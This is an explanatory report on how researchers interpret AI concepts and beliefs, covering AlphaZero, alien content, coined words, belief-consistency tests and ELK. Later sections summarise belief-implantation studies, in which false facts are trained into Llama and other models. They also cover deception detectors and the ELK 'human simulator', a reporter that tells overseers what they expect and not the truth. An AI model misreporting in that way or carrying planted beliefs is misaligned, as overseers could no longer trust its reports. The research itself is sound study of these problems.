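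In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural square for it. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, tempting Black to attack it with a pawn, and then retreated to e3. The pawn's advance weakens the defence of Black's king, although the detour looks like a waste of time. A few moves later White gives up the queen, which players value at 9 points, for a knight and a bishop worth 6 together. White stands better after this exchange if the pawn has advanced but is losing otherwise. Another puzzle for the same concept begins with a quiet queen move and leads White to sacrifice a pawn in front of White's own king. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before the training and two of four afterwards.

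AlphaZero believes that the best move in the first position is bishop to g5. Any chess player can understand that belief and use it to predict AlphaZero's next move. But we lack the words to say what kind of plan AlphaZero takes this to be. Schut and colleagues suggest that the concept involves using the opponent's weaknesses for long-term and preventive purposes, often by improving the placement of one's pieces. They admit that this description may not capture the concept, and that it isn't clear what makes the two puzzles examples of one concept.

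### A cause that fits no category

Cappelen and Dever (2024), in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, argue that AI systems may have alien content, meaning content that no current human word or phrase expresses. They used the SmartCredit example to ask how an output could mean something familiar. To illustrate alien content, they imagine a community in which people are dying younger and nobody knows why. Researchers feed a data-mining system medical records, weather patterns, crime reports, traffic data and much else. The system identifies a crucial factor and points to some hospital patients, a flock of migratory birds and a recent area of high pressure.

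The factor might be a disease that nobody had noticed, in which case we would only have to name it. But it might fit none of our categories, such as "disease" or "violence", and then we would hardly know what sort of thing to look for.

The pattern might also be a coincidence in the data. AlphaZero's victories are evidence that its plans are good, but the researchers in this story would need another check. If they could reduce whatever the system was detecting in a few towns, they could see whether people there lived longer, even before they understood what they had reduced.

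Cappelen and Dever accept that not every pattern counts as content. They imagine Alex, who claims that a pet rock is saying that it's snowing. When Beth objects that the rock has no beliefs and belongs to no community of speakers, Alex replies that rocks get their meanings from the position of their quartz crystals. This reply is unconvincing because nothing about the crystals explains why the rock should be right if it is snowing and wrong if it isn't. The data-mining system is a better candidate for having content, because it sorts cases and we can ask whether it has sorted them correctly.

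If a system does have alien content, we can't translate it, because we have nothing to translate it into. Cappelen and Dever propose two remedies, which they call bridging and integration.

Bridging means finding human content that is close enough to the system's. A description of a painting, for example, leaves out a lot of what the painting shows but still conveys part of it. Schut and colleagues' description of AlphaZero's plan is a bridge of this kind. They also mapped how the concept relates to named ones, and found links with "space", the territory a player controls, and with recapturing pieces. A commentator who had seen the game could use these descriptions to explain AlphaZero's choice. But someone who knew only that AlphaZero tends to improve the placement of its pieces would probably predict bishop to e3, the move the grandmaster played, because that improves a piece too. So a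 bridge can be good enough to explain a move afterwards but too loose to predict it. Researchers have also looked for formal conditions under which one set of concepts translates into another.

Integration means acquiring the new content ourselves. Suppose we introduce the word "gloobish" for whatever the data-mining system has found. Defining it as "has the feature that the system picks out when its red light flashes" is easy but gets us no closer to the content, just as we could define an English word as meaning whatever the first line of the *Iliad* means without knowing any Greek. Alternatively, "gloobish" could mean the feature itself, and our deference to the system would determine which feature that is. Putnam's example "elm" works this way, since it means elm rather than "the tree that experts call an elm".

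Cappelen and Dever want the second kind of deference but aren't sure we can have it. Perhaps we can defer only to someone we think knows more than we do, and an AI system may not know anything. This worry seems smaller for chess, since grandmasters already treat programs as authorities on which move is best.

The grandmasters' training was an attempt to integrate a concept without a word for it. It may have succeeded in part, but two puzzles out of four is far from mastery. A player could also have found AlphaZero's moves through a different idea that fit the same puzzles. To rule this out, we would need a position where the two ideas lead to different moves.

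### How strange can content be?

Cappelen and Dever's examples differ a good deal in how strange they are. Eklund, in *AI and Alien Languages*, sorts them into three grades.

The mildest case is an odd predicate like the philosopher Nelson Goodman's "grue". A thing is grue if it is green and someone observes it before a certain future date, or if it is blue and nobody observes it before then. Karl's interpreter had to rule out a similar meaning, "whale" up to 2100 and "trout" afterwards. Some such predicates may be too strange for us to learn in practice, but logically they work like "green".

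At the next grade, the parts of a sentence belong to unfamiliar logical categories. "Nora is asleep" has a name, which picks someone out, and a predicate, which describes her. Sentences in a language of this grade would consist of parts that do neither.

The strangest representations would have no truth conditions. Unlike "Nora is asleep", they would not be true in some circumstances and false in others. Cappelen and Dever suggest that a language model's outputs, if they mean anything, might instead express complicated constraints on probabilities.

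Eklund reserves the word "alien" for the second and third grades, because a language with odd predicates, the first grade, has the same structure as ours. The lifespan example belongs only to the first grade. So does the chess study, because the weights that Schut and colleagues found sort plans into those that fit the concept and those that don't, as a predicate does.

AlphaZero's concept is probably less odd than "grue". Every grue emerald seen so far is also green, so a pupil who learned from examples would learn "green". The student networks learned from examples to handle new positions, and the grandmasters may have too. AlphaZero may also have stranger content, but the method could not have found it, because it treated every concept as a direction that gives each position a score and discarded concepts that a student network could not learn.

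How strange a language looks is a poor guide to how strange its content is. Eklund imagines a language with the sentence "mortal senile wise", which seems to have no subject but might mean only that something is mortal, senile and wise. According to a review of his book *Alien Structure*, he counts a language as alien only if it represents things with a different structure, not if it merely has an unusual syntax. Sentences that look familiar might also differ in structure from ours. If humans learn language using special innate structures, as the linguist Noam Chomsky holds, then a network that learns by general methods might produce English sentences that lack the structure ours have. Eklund offers this as speculation and sees several problems with it. His main reason for believing that alien languages are possible is that he knows of no good argument that they aren't.

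Richardson (2026), in *How to Speak an Alien Language*, replies that human languages can represent whatever an alien one can. We can introduce a new word for whatever the alien expression stands for, much as we did with "gloobish". The content might still be alien to our understanding, in that nobody could grasp it directly on hearing the word. If Richardson is right, a report that uses the new word may well be true, but it is of little use if no listener can grasp it.

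Content without truth conditions raises a different problem. Cappelen and Dever point out that "ouch" expresses pain without stating anything, and that we can still report what it expresses by saying "She is in pain". Our report is true or false even though "ouch" is neither. We could perhaps describe an AI system's states in the same way, but this would not be ascribing a belief, because a belief must be capable of being wrong. If none of a system's states had truth conditions, it would have no beliefs to report.

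### Davidson against conceptual schemes

Davidson argued in "On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme" (1974) that nobody could make sense of content we can't translate. He was rejecting the idea that two communities might have conceptual schemes, or ways of organising experience, so different that neither could translate what the other said.

Davidson first considered a scheme that we could not translate at all. One possible reason to call it a scheme rather than noise is that it organises the world. But we can organise a cupboard only by arranging the things in it, so if others organise the world differently, they and we must both recognise some of the same things. We could then translate their words for those things. Another possible reason is that the scheme fits the evidence. Davidson thought this adds nothing to the claim that its sentences are largely true, so an alien scheme would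 have to be largely true but untranslatable.

Davidson denied that we understand what it would be for a sentence to be true if nobody could translate it into our language. We can say that "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white because we can translate the German. If we had no translation of an alien sentence, he argued, we could not say what would make it true.

Davidson then considered schemes that we could translate only in part. We can find a difference in concepts only after we have used charity to make sense of most of what people say. Even then, as with the yawl, we could attribute an odd remark to a different opinion rather than a different concept, and he thought there was no general way to decide. He concluded that it would be a mistake to say that such people have a different scheme, and that we can't say everyone shares a single scheme either.

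Cappelen and Dever give two replies. The first is that an interpreter could try everything Davidson recommends and still find no translation. We might recognise that a creature is acting intelligently and sorting objects into groups, but find that none of our categories match its groups.

This seems right, and the chess study is a mild example, but it counts against Davidson less than it may seem to. If we can see which objects a creature is sorting, we already share a lot with it. AlphaZero plays on the same board as we do, by the same rules, and also plays to win. Without these similarities, the grandmasters could not have recognised its moves as good, and nobody would have thought there was a concept to learn.

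Davidson might also say that AlphaZero and the grandmaster merely disagree about where to put the bishop. That is a fair description of a single puzzle. But if studying some puzzles helps a player solve others, the player has probably learned to recognise a kind of plan rather than just changed one opinion. The evidence for such learning is much better for the student networks than for the grandmasters.

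Cappelen and Dever consider their second reply more important. Davidson's method works only on beings that have beliefs and desires, or at least act rationally. An AI system might have none of these and still have content, perhaps because of how we use it. Davidson would deny this, since he thought that only a being with beliefs could mean anything. Even if Cappelen and Dever are right, their reply doesn't help someone who wants to report a system's beliefs, because such a system has no beliefs to report. AlphaZero is also a poor example of such a system, because we can explain its moves very well by what it takes to be good for its side, as Dennett does with his chess computer.

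### Coining the words

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, propose inventing new words for machine concepts and for human concepts that we want to teach to machines. They think existing words make us overlook differences between machine concepts and our own. For example, researchers found a unit in a neural network that was active when a text was positive and called it the "sentiment neuron". A new word would have reminded them that the network's concept might not match ours.

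One objection is that we can already describe any concept if we take long enough. Hewitt and colleagues grant that this may be true, but they ask us to imagine having to describe a house every time we wanted to mention one. Short words are also much easier than long descriptions to combine into new words, such as "houseboat" and "courthouse".

Researchers can teach a language model a new word by adding a token to its vocabulary and training only the vector for that token. In one experiment, they gave Google's model Gemma a word for variety. Without the word, Gemma nearly always chose 5 or 7 when asked to guess a number from 1 to 9, so even 100 guesses would have found a randomly chosen number only about 20% of the time. Its guesses varied much more when the prompt included the new word.

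This word gave the model a human concept, but Hewitt and colleagues trained another that was meant to give people one of the model's concepts. They had Gemma score its own answers and trained the word on the ones it scored highest. When they asked for answers that were "extremely" good in this new sense, Gemma gave them an average of 3.8 out of 5, compared with 3.2 when they asked for the opposite. When asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely *not* good in this sense, Gemma refused and warned about hazardous ingredients. The difference in scores is small, but the refusal fits Gemma's earlier scoring, in which it often gave refusals its lowest marks.

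Later in the year, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues trained new words for seven simple concepts in a small version of Gemma (*Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, 2025). They also asked the model what the words meant, although its training had included no definitions. They checked its answers by using them in prompts in place of the new words. The percentages below show how far each version of the prompt moved the model from its usual behaviour towards that of the training examples. A figure above 100% means the model went further than the examples did.

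| Concept | New word | Model's description | Best one-word synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Average for all seven | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The model's descriptions often worked nearly as well as the new words, so we can sometimes put a model's concept into human language just by asking for a description. But a description can have the right effect without being accurate. For example, Gemma described the word for wrong answers as meaning truncated sentences, missing words or random characters, "like a digital shrug". Such answers would be wrong, but deliberately wrong answers are usually complete sentences.

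When Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma for synonyms of the word for one-sentence answers, its list included "lack". Most people would be puzzled by the request "Give me a lack answer", but adding it to a question cut the average length of Gemma's answers from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. It also worked on a larger model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, whose median answer fell from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym for brevity.

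This use of "lack" is close to ordinary English, since a person might guess that a "lack answer" leaves things out. Still, the result supports Cappelen and Dever's warning that an AI system might use our words to express contents of its own. Nobody would have noticed anything unusual about "lack" without trying the word in a prompt, whereas the friend's use of "yawl" looked odd straight away because the boat was in front of us.

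Most of these experiments taught models concepts that people already had. *Concept Tokens* (2026) describes a similar method that trains a new token on many definitions of a concept. Using the token in an instruction encourages the matching behaviour, and negating the token discourages that behaviour. The method works only if somebody can write the definitions. Hewitt and colleagues went a little further by training a word for answers that a stronger model would find more probable. People have no ordinary word for such answers and could not easily pick them out, but the researchers could still define them in a phrase.

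Nobody can yet do even that for AlphaZero's plan with the bishop. We could coin a word for the plan today, and a commentator who had never studied the puzzles might use the word as Putnam used "elm". The commentator could then say truly that AlphaZero believes a position calls for such a plan, without having any idea which move AlphaZero will play.

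## Sixteen answers from one number: testing beliefs in language models

The commentator's report about AlphaZero's plan was true but didn't help anyone predict the next move. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested whether belief reports about language models are more useful for predicting what the models do. They took their question from a version of interpretationism that Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman stated in 2025. On this view, a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if those beliefs and desires predict its actions well enough, assuming that it is rational.

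The test is also relevant to people who reject interpretationism. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) points out that some philosophers identify beliefs with dispositions to act, and that these philosophers, like interpretationists, look at how a system would behave in a range of circumstances.

### One patient, sixteen questions

One of Smolin and Wilder's cases is a 70-year-old man who doesn't smoke and reports no diabetes or high blood pressure. They asked each model 16 questions about whether he has chronic kidney disease. Three were about how likely it is: the model had to give a probability, choose an answer between "very unlikely" and "very likely", and pick one of five ranges. The other 13 asked for a decision. One asked simply whether to screen the man for the disease, and the other 12 came in three framings, such as these:

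- Threshold: screen him if the probability that he has the disease is at least 33.3%.
- Bet: accept or decline a bet that gains 2 points if he has the disease and loses 1 point if he doesn't.
- Costs: screen him or not, given that missing the disease is twice as bad as screening a healthy person.

For someone who wants the best result on average, these are the same decision. A bet that gains r points or loses 1 breaks even when the probability of winning is 1/(r + 1), which is 1/3 when r is 2. Smolin and Wilder also used r = 4, 9 and 19, which give thresholds of 20%, 10% and 5%.

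They did this for 500 people from a US health survey and for 500 cases in each of two other domains. One was Werewolf, a game in which players with secret roles try to identify the werewolves among them. The model read what one player could see and judged whether another player was a werewolf. The other was social-science experiments, where the model judged which of two groups would give the higher average answer. In one experiment, people read a news story about either the stock market or a phone company, then said how blue-collar workers had fared in the past year.

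The researchers supposed that a single degree of belief, z, between 0 and 1, underlies a model's 16 answers about a case. z is a latent variable, an unobserved quantity proposed to explain a pattern among observed ones. They fitted their equations to most of the cases. For each remaining case, they inferred z from some of the answers and used it to predict the others. For example, they used the three answers about likelihood to predict the 13 decisions, and then did the reverse.

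### From belief to action

For each decision, the equation is:

logit P(act) = α + β × logit(z)

"Act" means to screen the patient, accept the bet or make the corresponding choice. The logit of a probability p is the natural logarithm of its odds, p/(1 − p). The intercept α and the slope β can differ from question to question, but β must be positive, so that a stronger belief always makes acting more likely. Without a restriction like this, any 16 answers would pass the test, because a single number with enough decimal places can encode them all. When a model reports a probability, the researchers assume that the figure varies randomly around z.

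A stricter version uses the same α and β for all the questions that imply a threshold, τ:

logit P(act) = α + β × (logit(z) − logit(τ))

Suppose a model believes to degree 0.6 that the patient is ill, and the threshold is 1/3. Let the intercept be 0 and the slope 3. Then:

- Odds for the belief: 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5
- Odds for the threshold: (1/3) / (2/3) = 0.5
- Odds of acting: (1.5 / 0.5)³ = 27
- Probability of acting: 27/28 ≈ 0.96

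The slope determines how sharply the model's behaviour changes around the threshold:

| Degree of belief | Probability of acting, slope 3 | Probability of acting, slope 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.11 | 0.41 |
| 1/3 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.96 | 0.63 |

With a slope of 3, knowing the belief is nearly enough to predict what the model will do at 0.6, but with a slope of 0.5 it helps only a little. An intercept other than 0 would move the point at which the model is equally likely to act or not, and that point would no longer match the instructions.

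### Strong models and weak ones

The method worked well for the most capable of the nine models. When such a model gave different answers to a question in two cases, the prediction put the cases in the right order 80–95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It also accounted for 60–90% of the variation in the answers. The scores were much lower for weaker models. These models were more likely to act when the inferred belief was stronger, but the relationship was weak and noisy, as in the right-hand column of the table.

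For a harder test, Smolin and Wilder fitted the stricter equation to two of the three framings and used it on the third. They did the same with the three domains, and also changed the framing and domain together. For the most capable models, the predictions still ordered cases almost perfectly and accounted for roughly 60–80% of the variation. So someone who had learned how such a model decides about kidney patients and werewolves could predict its bets on a social-science experiment, given a few of its other answers about that experiment. The equation transferred much less well for the weaker models.

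Asking a strong model for a probability was nearly as good as inferring its belief from all its other answers. For the best models, the stated probability alone gave over 90% of the predictive performance. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest model whose thresholds the researchers plotted, also acted close to the thresholds in its instructions. Weaker models often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to make the equivalent decision in another framing, possibly out of caution about losing rather than confusion. Smolin and Wilder suggest that even these models have degrees of belief, but don't reliably turn them into the probabilities and decisions a prompt asks for.

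In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) doubted that bets would reveal a language model's beliefs. We can find out how confident people are by offering them bets, but a language model can't receive the money and may not care about it. These results answer that doubt, because the strong models recommended bets that fitted their probabilities.

A less impressive explanation is possible. The prompts told the models to reason before answering, so a model could have written down a probability each time and compared it with the threshold. But it would still have had to arrive at similar probabilities in response to differently worded prompts, and this stability is much of what we expect of a belief.

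The experiment tells us less about what the models want. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) describe beliefs, desires and actions as a triad in which we can often work out one from the other two. We can usually guess that an animal wants food or safety, but we are much less sure what a language model wants, if anything, so its actions are harder to interpret. Smolin and Wilder avoided this difficulty by stating the payoffs in most of the prompts. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), Goldstein and Levinstein found the evidence inconclusive on whether language models have the stable dispositions to act that beliefs and desires require. The new results add some evidence of such dispositions, but only for single decisions with goals that someone else has set.

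### Changing its mind while thinking

Strong models now do much of their reasoning in writing before they answer, and their beliefs can change as they reason. Smolin and Wilder had two models, Google's Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, reason about 30 cases in each domain. For each case, they sampled five separate pieces of reasoning, which didn't have to end in a number, and then asked for a probability five times after each piece. About half the variation among a model's 25 answers to the same case was due to differences between the pieces of reasoning.

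A sentence like "DeepSeek believes that Jamie is a werewolf" is therefore ambiguous between what the model tends to conclude from the transcript of the game and what it has concluded in one conversation. The researchers could generally predict answers in one line of reasoning from answers in another with some success, so the model's separate runs do have beliefs in common. But evidence from the same line of reasoning usually worked better, sometimes much better. Similarly, if a detective reads a file twice and forms a different suspicion each time, we have to say when she held the one we are reporting.

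A prompt can also change what a model believes about itself. Smith and colleagues told Google's model Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, and then found Gemini very hard to persuade otherwise. By contrast, when they gave Gemini more theatrical roles, such as a secret agent guarding documents under the White House, it nearly always dropped them when told to stop role-playing. They think the Qwen prompt changed Gemini's belief, whereas the theatrical prompts probably only started role-play. A researcher who took Gemini's usual answer as its fixed belief would wrongly conclude that it was lying when it called itself Qwen.

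### Keeping a log of thoughts

We could also look for a model's beliefs in its activations. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that researchers aim for "thought logging", a system that would list another system's beliefs, goals and other attitudes as they change. His example of a simple log, for a chess player, goes roughly like this:

- Goal: to win this game.
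- Judgement, with confidence 0.8: moving the queen to f8 will win.
- Goal: to move the queen to f8.
- Action: the move itself.

A list of a system's active concepts would not be enough to establish what it believes. If the concepts of killing and of humans are both active, the system might be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. We also have to distinguish between believing that something will happen, wanting it to happen and merely supposing it. Lewis's interpreter faced the same task with Karl, but Chalmers points out that with an AI system we can get close to full knowledge of the computation in practice.

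Chalmers allows that some entries may contain propositions that we cannot express in our language or the system's. We might then need new notation, which might still capture them only imperfectly. AlphaZero's idea about the bishop could be one such entry. The log could record the move in ordinary chess notation, but someone would have to invent a symbol for the plan.

To fill in a log, we need to know what makes an internal state mean what it does. Chalmers distinguishes the information a state carries, which probes mostly test for, from the use the system makes of it, which interventions test for. He reports a widespread view that neither is enough alone, because information works well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as democracy, and use is often consistent with several meanings.

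A feature's use and the information it carries can also suggest slightly different concepts. Researchers at Anthropic found a feature in their model Claude 3 Sonnet that responded especially to text and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge. When they amplified it, Claude talked obsessively about that bridge. But Chalmers notes that other bridges can activate the feature too. Its use therefore suggests the concept of one bridge, while its information suggests a slightly wider one. A log that recorded only "Golden Gate Bridge" would omit this difference.

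Nobody can yet keep a full log of a model's beliefs. A probe finds only what researchers know to look for, so it can't produce an open-ended list. A model's written reasoning looks more like a log, but it often leaves things out or misstates why the model gave its answer.

### Four standards for an inner belief

Herrmann and Levinstein ask what a state inside a language model would have to be like to count as a belief. They look for an internal mark by which the model distinguishes sentences it takes to be true from those it takes to be false, and they set four criteria, each of which a model can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

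- Accuracy: the mark should mostly be right about things the model ought to know.
- Coherence: the marks should fit together. If the model marks "Paris is in France" as true, it should mark "Paris is not in France" as false, and rewording a sentence without changing its meaning should make no difference.
- Uniformity: the same kind of mark should work for different subjects, such as cities, numbers and job applicants.
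- Use: the model should rely on the mark in deciding what to write. If researchers change the mark on "Umbrellas help keep people dry" to false, the model should give worse advice about going out in the rain.

The accuracy criterion is a version of the principle of charity. Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge that Lewis's standard, based on what it would be reasonable for the believer to think, may be more attractive philosophically. But it is hard to say which falsehoods a system should reasonably believe after reading much of the internet, and much easier to check whether a claim such as "Paris is in France" is true.

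No single criterion is enough. In earlier work, the same two philosophers tested a probe that other researchers had trained on statements such as "Penguins can fly". It was over 80% accurate on a set of common facts, but only 40% to 60% accurate when they added statements containing "not", so it had not found truth. Adding such sentences is easy, but researchers can train and test probes only on sentences whose truth is settled, and nearly all of these are also easy to check online and accepted by scientists. A mark for "accepted by scientists" could therefore pass the test for accuracy and be fairly coherent. It would differ from a mark for truth mainly on unsettled questions, where we would most like to know what the model thinks.

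Friedman and Duede (2026) conclude in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that internal methods are currently "too fragile" to identify beliefs. They point to Othello-GPT, where changing the labels from "black" and "white" to "mine" and "yours" gave very different results, and suspect that "true" could likewise have alternatives such as "widely believed by experts". They also doubt that a probe can tell belief from acceptance. A lawyer may accept for the length of a trial that her client is innocent, and plan accordingly, without believing it. Acceptance changes with what is at stake, while belief responds to evidence and stays much the same across situations. To tell them apart, we have to watch what someone does as the situation changes.

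So Friedman and Duede want researchers to start with a model's behaviour in many kinds of conversation and let that guide the search inside the model. In a comparison they borrow from neuroscience, nobody who studied only an ostrich feather would discover that birds fly.

Smolin and Wilder's test partly answers the worry about acceptance. They varied how bad it was to miss a case, from 2 to 19 times as bad as a false alarm, and for the strong models a single degree of belief predicted the decisions throughout. It should have predicted them less well if those models had merely accepted that a patient was ill whenever a mistake would be serious. But the models might decide differently if the stakes were real, just as a lawyer might answer hypothetical questions differently from how she conducts a trial.

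Friedman and Duede are right that a probe alone is weak evidence, but behaviour can mislead too. The route-finding network's turns suggested that it had a false map of Manhattan, and researchers found the accurate one only by reading and changing its activations.

### Cakes at 450 degrees

Researchers can also study belief by implanting one in a model and testing how deeply the model holds it. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to implant 24 false claims in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. Some were plausible, such as a false report of a recent event. Others were absurd to anyone who knew the subject, such as the claim that gravity weakens with the cube of the distance. The researchers used three methods: a persuasive prompt, direct edits to the model's weights, and further training on 40,000 invented documents that took the claim for granted, mixed with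 an equal number of ordinary web pages.

They first tested whether the model used the claim when the task didn't mention it. For the claim that cakes usually bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, they asked the model to write software for a smart oven, write safety rules for commercial bakeries and estimate a bakery's maintenance costs. Prompting and training on documents both worked well on such tasks, except with some of the absurd claims, but editing the weights worked badly.

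The two successful methods gave different results when the researchers challenged the model. They told it that it had just learned something false and should rely on common sense, or had another model argue with it over four turns. Prompted models often gave up the claim, while models trained on documents usually kept it and sometimes tried to persuade their opponent. The absurd claims were again less secure. The model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. This is probably one of Schwitzgebel's in-between cases, and saying that the model believes gravity follows an inverse cube law would help only in predicting its calculations.

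The internal evidence was harder to interpret. An ordinary truth probe tended to class the implanted claims as true after either prompting or training, although the prompted models soon abandoned them under pressure. Slocum and colleagues then implanted true and false claims together in a smaller model and trained a stricter probe to distinguish the falsehoods from genuine facts. It picked out most of the falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones. The researchers warn that a detectable difference doesn't necessarily mean the model disbelieves a claim. For example, the invented documents contained more words of surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probe may have relied on traces of this.

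Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to train a model to believe any fact placed in a special part of its prompt. They counted an answer as showing belief only if the model acted on the fact without mentioning where it came from. Training with 10,000 invented facts raised the share of such answers from 9% to 86% on simple questions about facts not used in training. Words such as "false" and "wrong" also rarely appeared in a readout of the model's activations. They then rewarded the model for using the fact without citing the prompt, which raised its scores further. But as they point out, this was close to training on the measure of belief, so the higher scores are harder to trust.

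### Would a slightly different concept pass?

In all these experiments, the researchers name the proposition. They ask about "chronic kidney disease" and, if the answers fit together, say that the model believes to some degree that the patient has chronic kidney disease. The analysis below, which is original to this report, suggests that a model could pass Smolin and Wilder's test while using a slightly different concept.

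Doctors call a kidney disease chronic only if it has lasted at least three months. A model might instead use "chronic kidney disease" for any patient whose kidneys are working badly now. Suppose a woman's kidneys began to fail last week because of dehydration and will probably recover. The model puts the probability of "chronic kidney disease" at 0.9, calls the disease very likely, recommends screening at every threshold and accepts every bet. All its answers come from one degree of belief, so it passes the test as perfectly coherent, even though the belief is not about chronic kidney disease as doctors understand it.

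Smolin and Wilder's further checks would not reveal that a model was using the wrong concept. Representing the latent belief with two numbers predicted the answers no better than using one. That is evidence that the questions didn't call up different concepts, but the one concept they called up could still be wrong. They also found that strong models' decisions contained little information about the truth beyond what was in the inferred belief. This would also be true of a model that based every decision on the wrong concept.

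Their patients were also unlikely to reveal the difference between the two concepts. Their published example gives a man's age, sex, weight for height, salt intake and similar facts, but no kidney measurements and nothing about how long any problem has lasted. A 70-year-old with diabetes is more likely than a healthy 30-year-old to fit either concept, so the model would rank such people in much the same order whichever concept it used.

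To separate two concepts, we need cases on which they disagree, with the deciding fact in the description:

| What the prompt asks | A nearby concept | A case that separates them |
|---|---|---|
| Does the patient have chronic kidney disease? | Kidneys that are working badly now | Kidneys that began to fail last week and should soon recover |
| Is this player a werewolf? | A player who behaves like a werewolf | A player who lies and stirs up suspicion, but whom the game has revealed to be an ordinary villager |
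| Is the true average higher in group A? | An average that is noticeably higher | A change that should raise everyone's answer by a tiny amount |

Some games of Werewolf already contain something close to the second case. The Seer can learn another player's true role at night. If the model is reading the game from the Seer's side and the Seer has found that Jamie is a villager, the model should be almost certain that Jamie is not a werewolf, however badly Jamie has behaved.

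A wrong answer alone would not show a difference in concepts, because the model might have overlooked the deciding fact. As with the friend who calls a ketch a yawl, we can check this with a further question, here how long the woman's kidneys have been failing. If the answer is three years, the model has misread the case. If the answer is one week and the model still calls the disease chronic, it probably classifies patients differently than doctors do. The model's definition of "chronic" would be weaker evidence, since GPT-4o could define a rhyme scheme and then fail to rhyme.

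A strong model's training data contains the medical definition many times, so the model is unlikely to make this particular mistake. The example only shows what the test can't detect. If the model did make the mistake, Burge might still say that it believed the woman had chronic kidney disease, provided that a model can defer to doctors as his patient did. That belief report would then be true, but it would mislead a doctor who used it to predict which other patients the model would identify as having the disease.

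Researchers could implant beliefs to find out how much of this the 16 questions miss. They could train one copy of a model on documents that use "chronic kidney disease" for short-term kidney failure too, and leave another copy alone. If both copies did equally well on the original test, the test would have missed a known difference. The researchers could then add patients like the woman with dehydration to the test and see whether the copies answered differently.

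Not every difference of this kind needs to be settled. Smith and colleagues give the example of someone who arrives at work and says that they left their keycard at home. We could describe them as believing that it is in the bedroom, on some flat surface or in a coat pocket. Many such descriptions predict the same behaviour, and there may be no fact about which of them gives the exact content of the belief. The kidney example is different because the two concepts predict different answers about a patient whom a doctor could meet. But if two concepts differed only on patients whom nobody could ever meet, an interpretationist might say that nothing determines which one the model has.

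It is harder to find a difference that nobody has thought of. Researchers could start with disagreements, as the search for AlphaZero's concepts did. They could collect cases in which a coherent model confidently disagrees with experts, give both sides all the relevant facts, and keep the cases where the disagreement persists. Anything the remaining patients had in common might mark the boundary of the model's concept, but the researchers might find nothing in common that they could put into words.

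## A diamond in a vault: when one set of concepts can be translated into another

Researchers can check a model's concept of chronic kidney disease against doctors' concept only if the doctors know which patients have it. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, describes a hypothetical system that knows things its users cannot check. The system runs the SmartVault, a building that guards a diamond with machinery too complicated for people to operate. Given a possible series of actions, it predicts what a camera in the vault will show afterwards. People judge which predicted videos look good, and the system learns to choose actions that lead to such videos.

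Some of those actions might let a thief swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. The video would still show a diamond, but to predict that video correctly, the system apparently has to work out that a fake will be on the pedestal. Christiano and colleagues say that it then "knows" the diamond is gone, and they ask how we could train it to tell us.

### Two reporters

The obvious method is to train an extra part of the network, which they call the reporter, to read the system's activations and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?" People supply the answers in cases where they are sure what happened. This training could produce either of two reporters:

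- The direct translator works out what the system's internal state implies about the diamond, and says so.
- The human simulator looks only at the actions and the predicted video, works out what a person watching would conclude, and says that.

| What happens | Person watching | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays where it is | "It's there" | "It's there" | "It's there" |
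| A thief carries it off in full view | "It's gone" | "It's gone" | "It's gone" |
| A thief tapes a crooked photograph over the camera and takes it | "It's gone" | "It's gone" | "It's gone" |
| A thief leaves a perfect fake | "It's there" | "It's gone" | "It's there" |

The training data can include only cases like the top three, because the people supplying the answers would get the last one wrong. Both reporters therefore have the same error in training, so their scores can't be used to pick out the honest one. If the people sometimes make mistakes, the human simulator scores better than the honest reporter, because it copies their mistakes. Smolin and Wilder's sixteen questions would not expose the simulator either, because all its answers about a perfect fake would fit a single high degree of belief that the diamond is there.

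We could try to add harder cases where, for example, one person operates the vault, tries to fool another, and then supplies the true answer. A reporter that imitates the person watching would make mistakes on these cases. But suppose a person could think of a hundred weaknesses in the camera's software. A reporter that imitates a very patient observer who checks for all hundred would still get every answer right. It would fail only when the system used a trick that depends on something no human understands, such as an unknown fact about transistors.

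Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes another proposal, which compares two worlds with identical footage, one in which the diamond is safe and one in which a thief has hacked the camera. The human simulator must give the same answer in both, so we could reward reporters whose answers differ. This would rule out a pure human simulator, but a reporter could also earn the reward by basing its answers on some difference between the worlds unrelated to the diamond.

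### A model of the world without diamonds

The difficulty of translation depends on what the system's model of the world contains. If the model has a variable for what is at each position in space, the translator only has to find the position that contains the diamond and check whether that position is inside the vault. If the model contains only atoms, the translator also needs a rule for which arrangements of atoms are diamonds. This makes the translation longer, but a chemist could write the rule.

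The model might not represent diamonds or atoms at all. Christiano and colleagues worry most about "messy" differences, where the system's variables are not even abstractions that a person would recognise. Nobody could then say which combination of them corresponds to the diamond. Training might also favour the human simulator instead of the translator, because researchers often encourage networks to find simple solutions. The translator becomes more complicated as the system's model moves further from ours, but the human simulator never has to be more complicated than a human's model, so past some point it is the simpler of the two.

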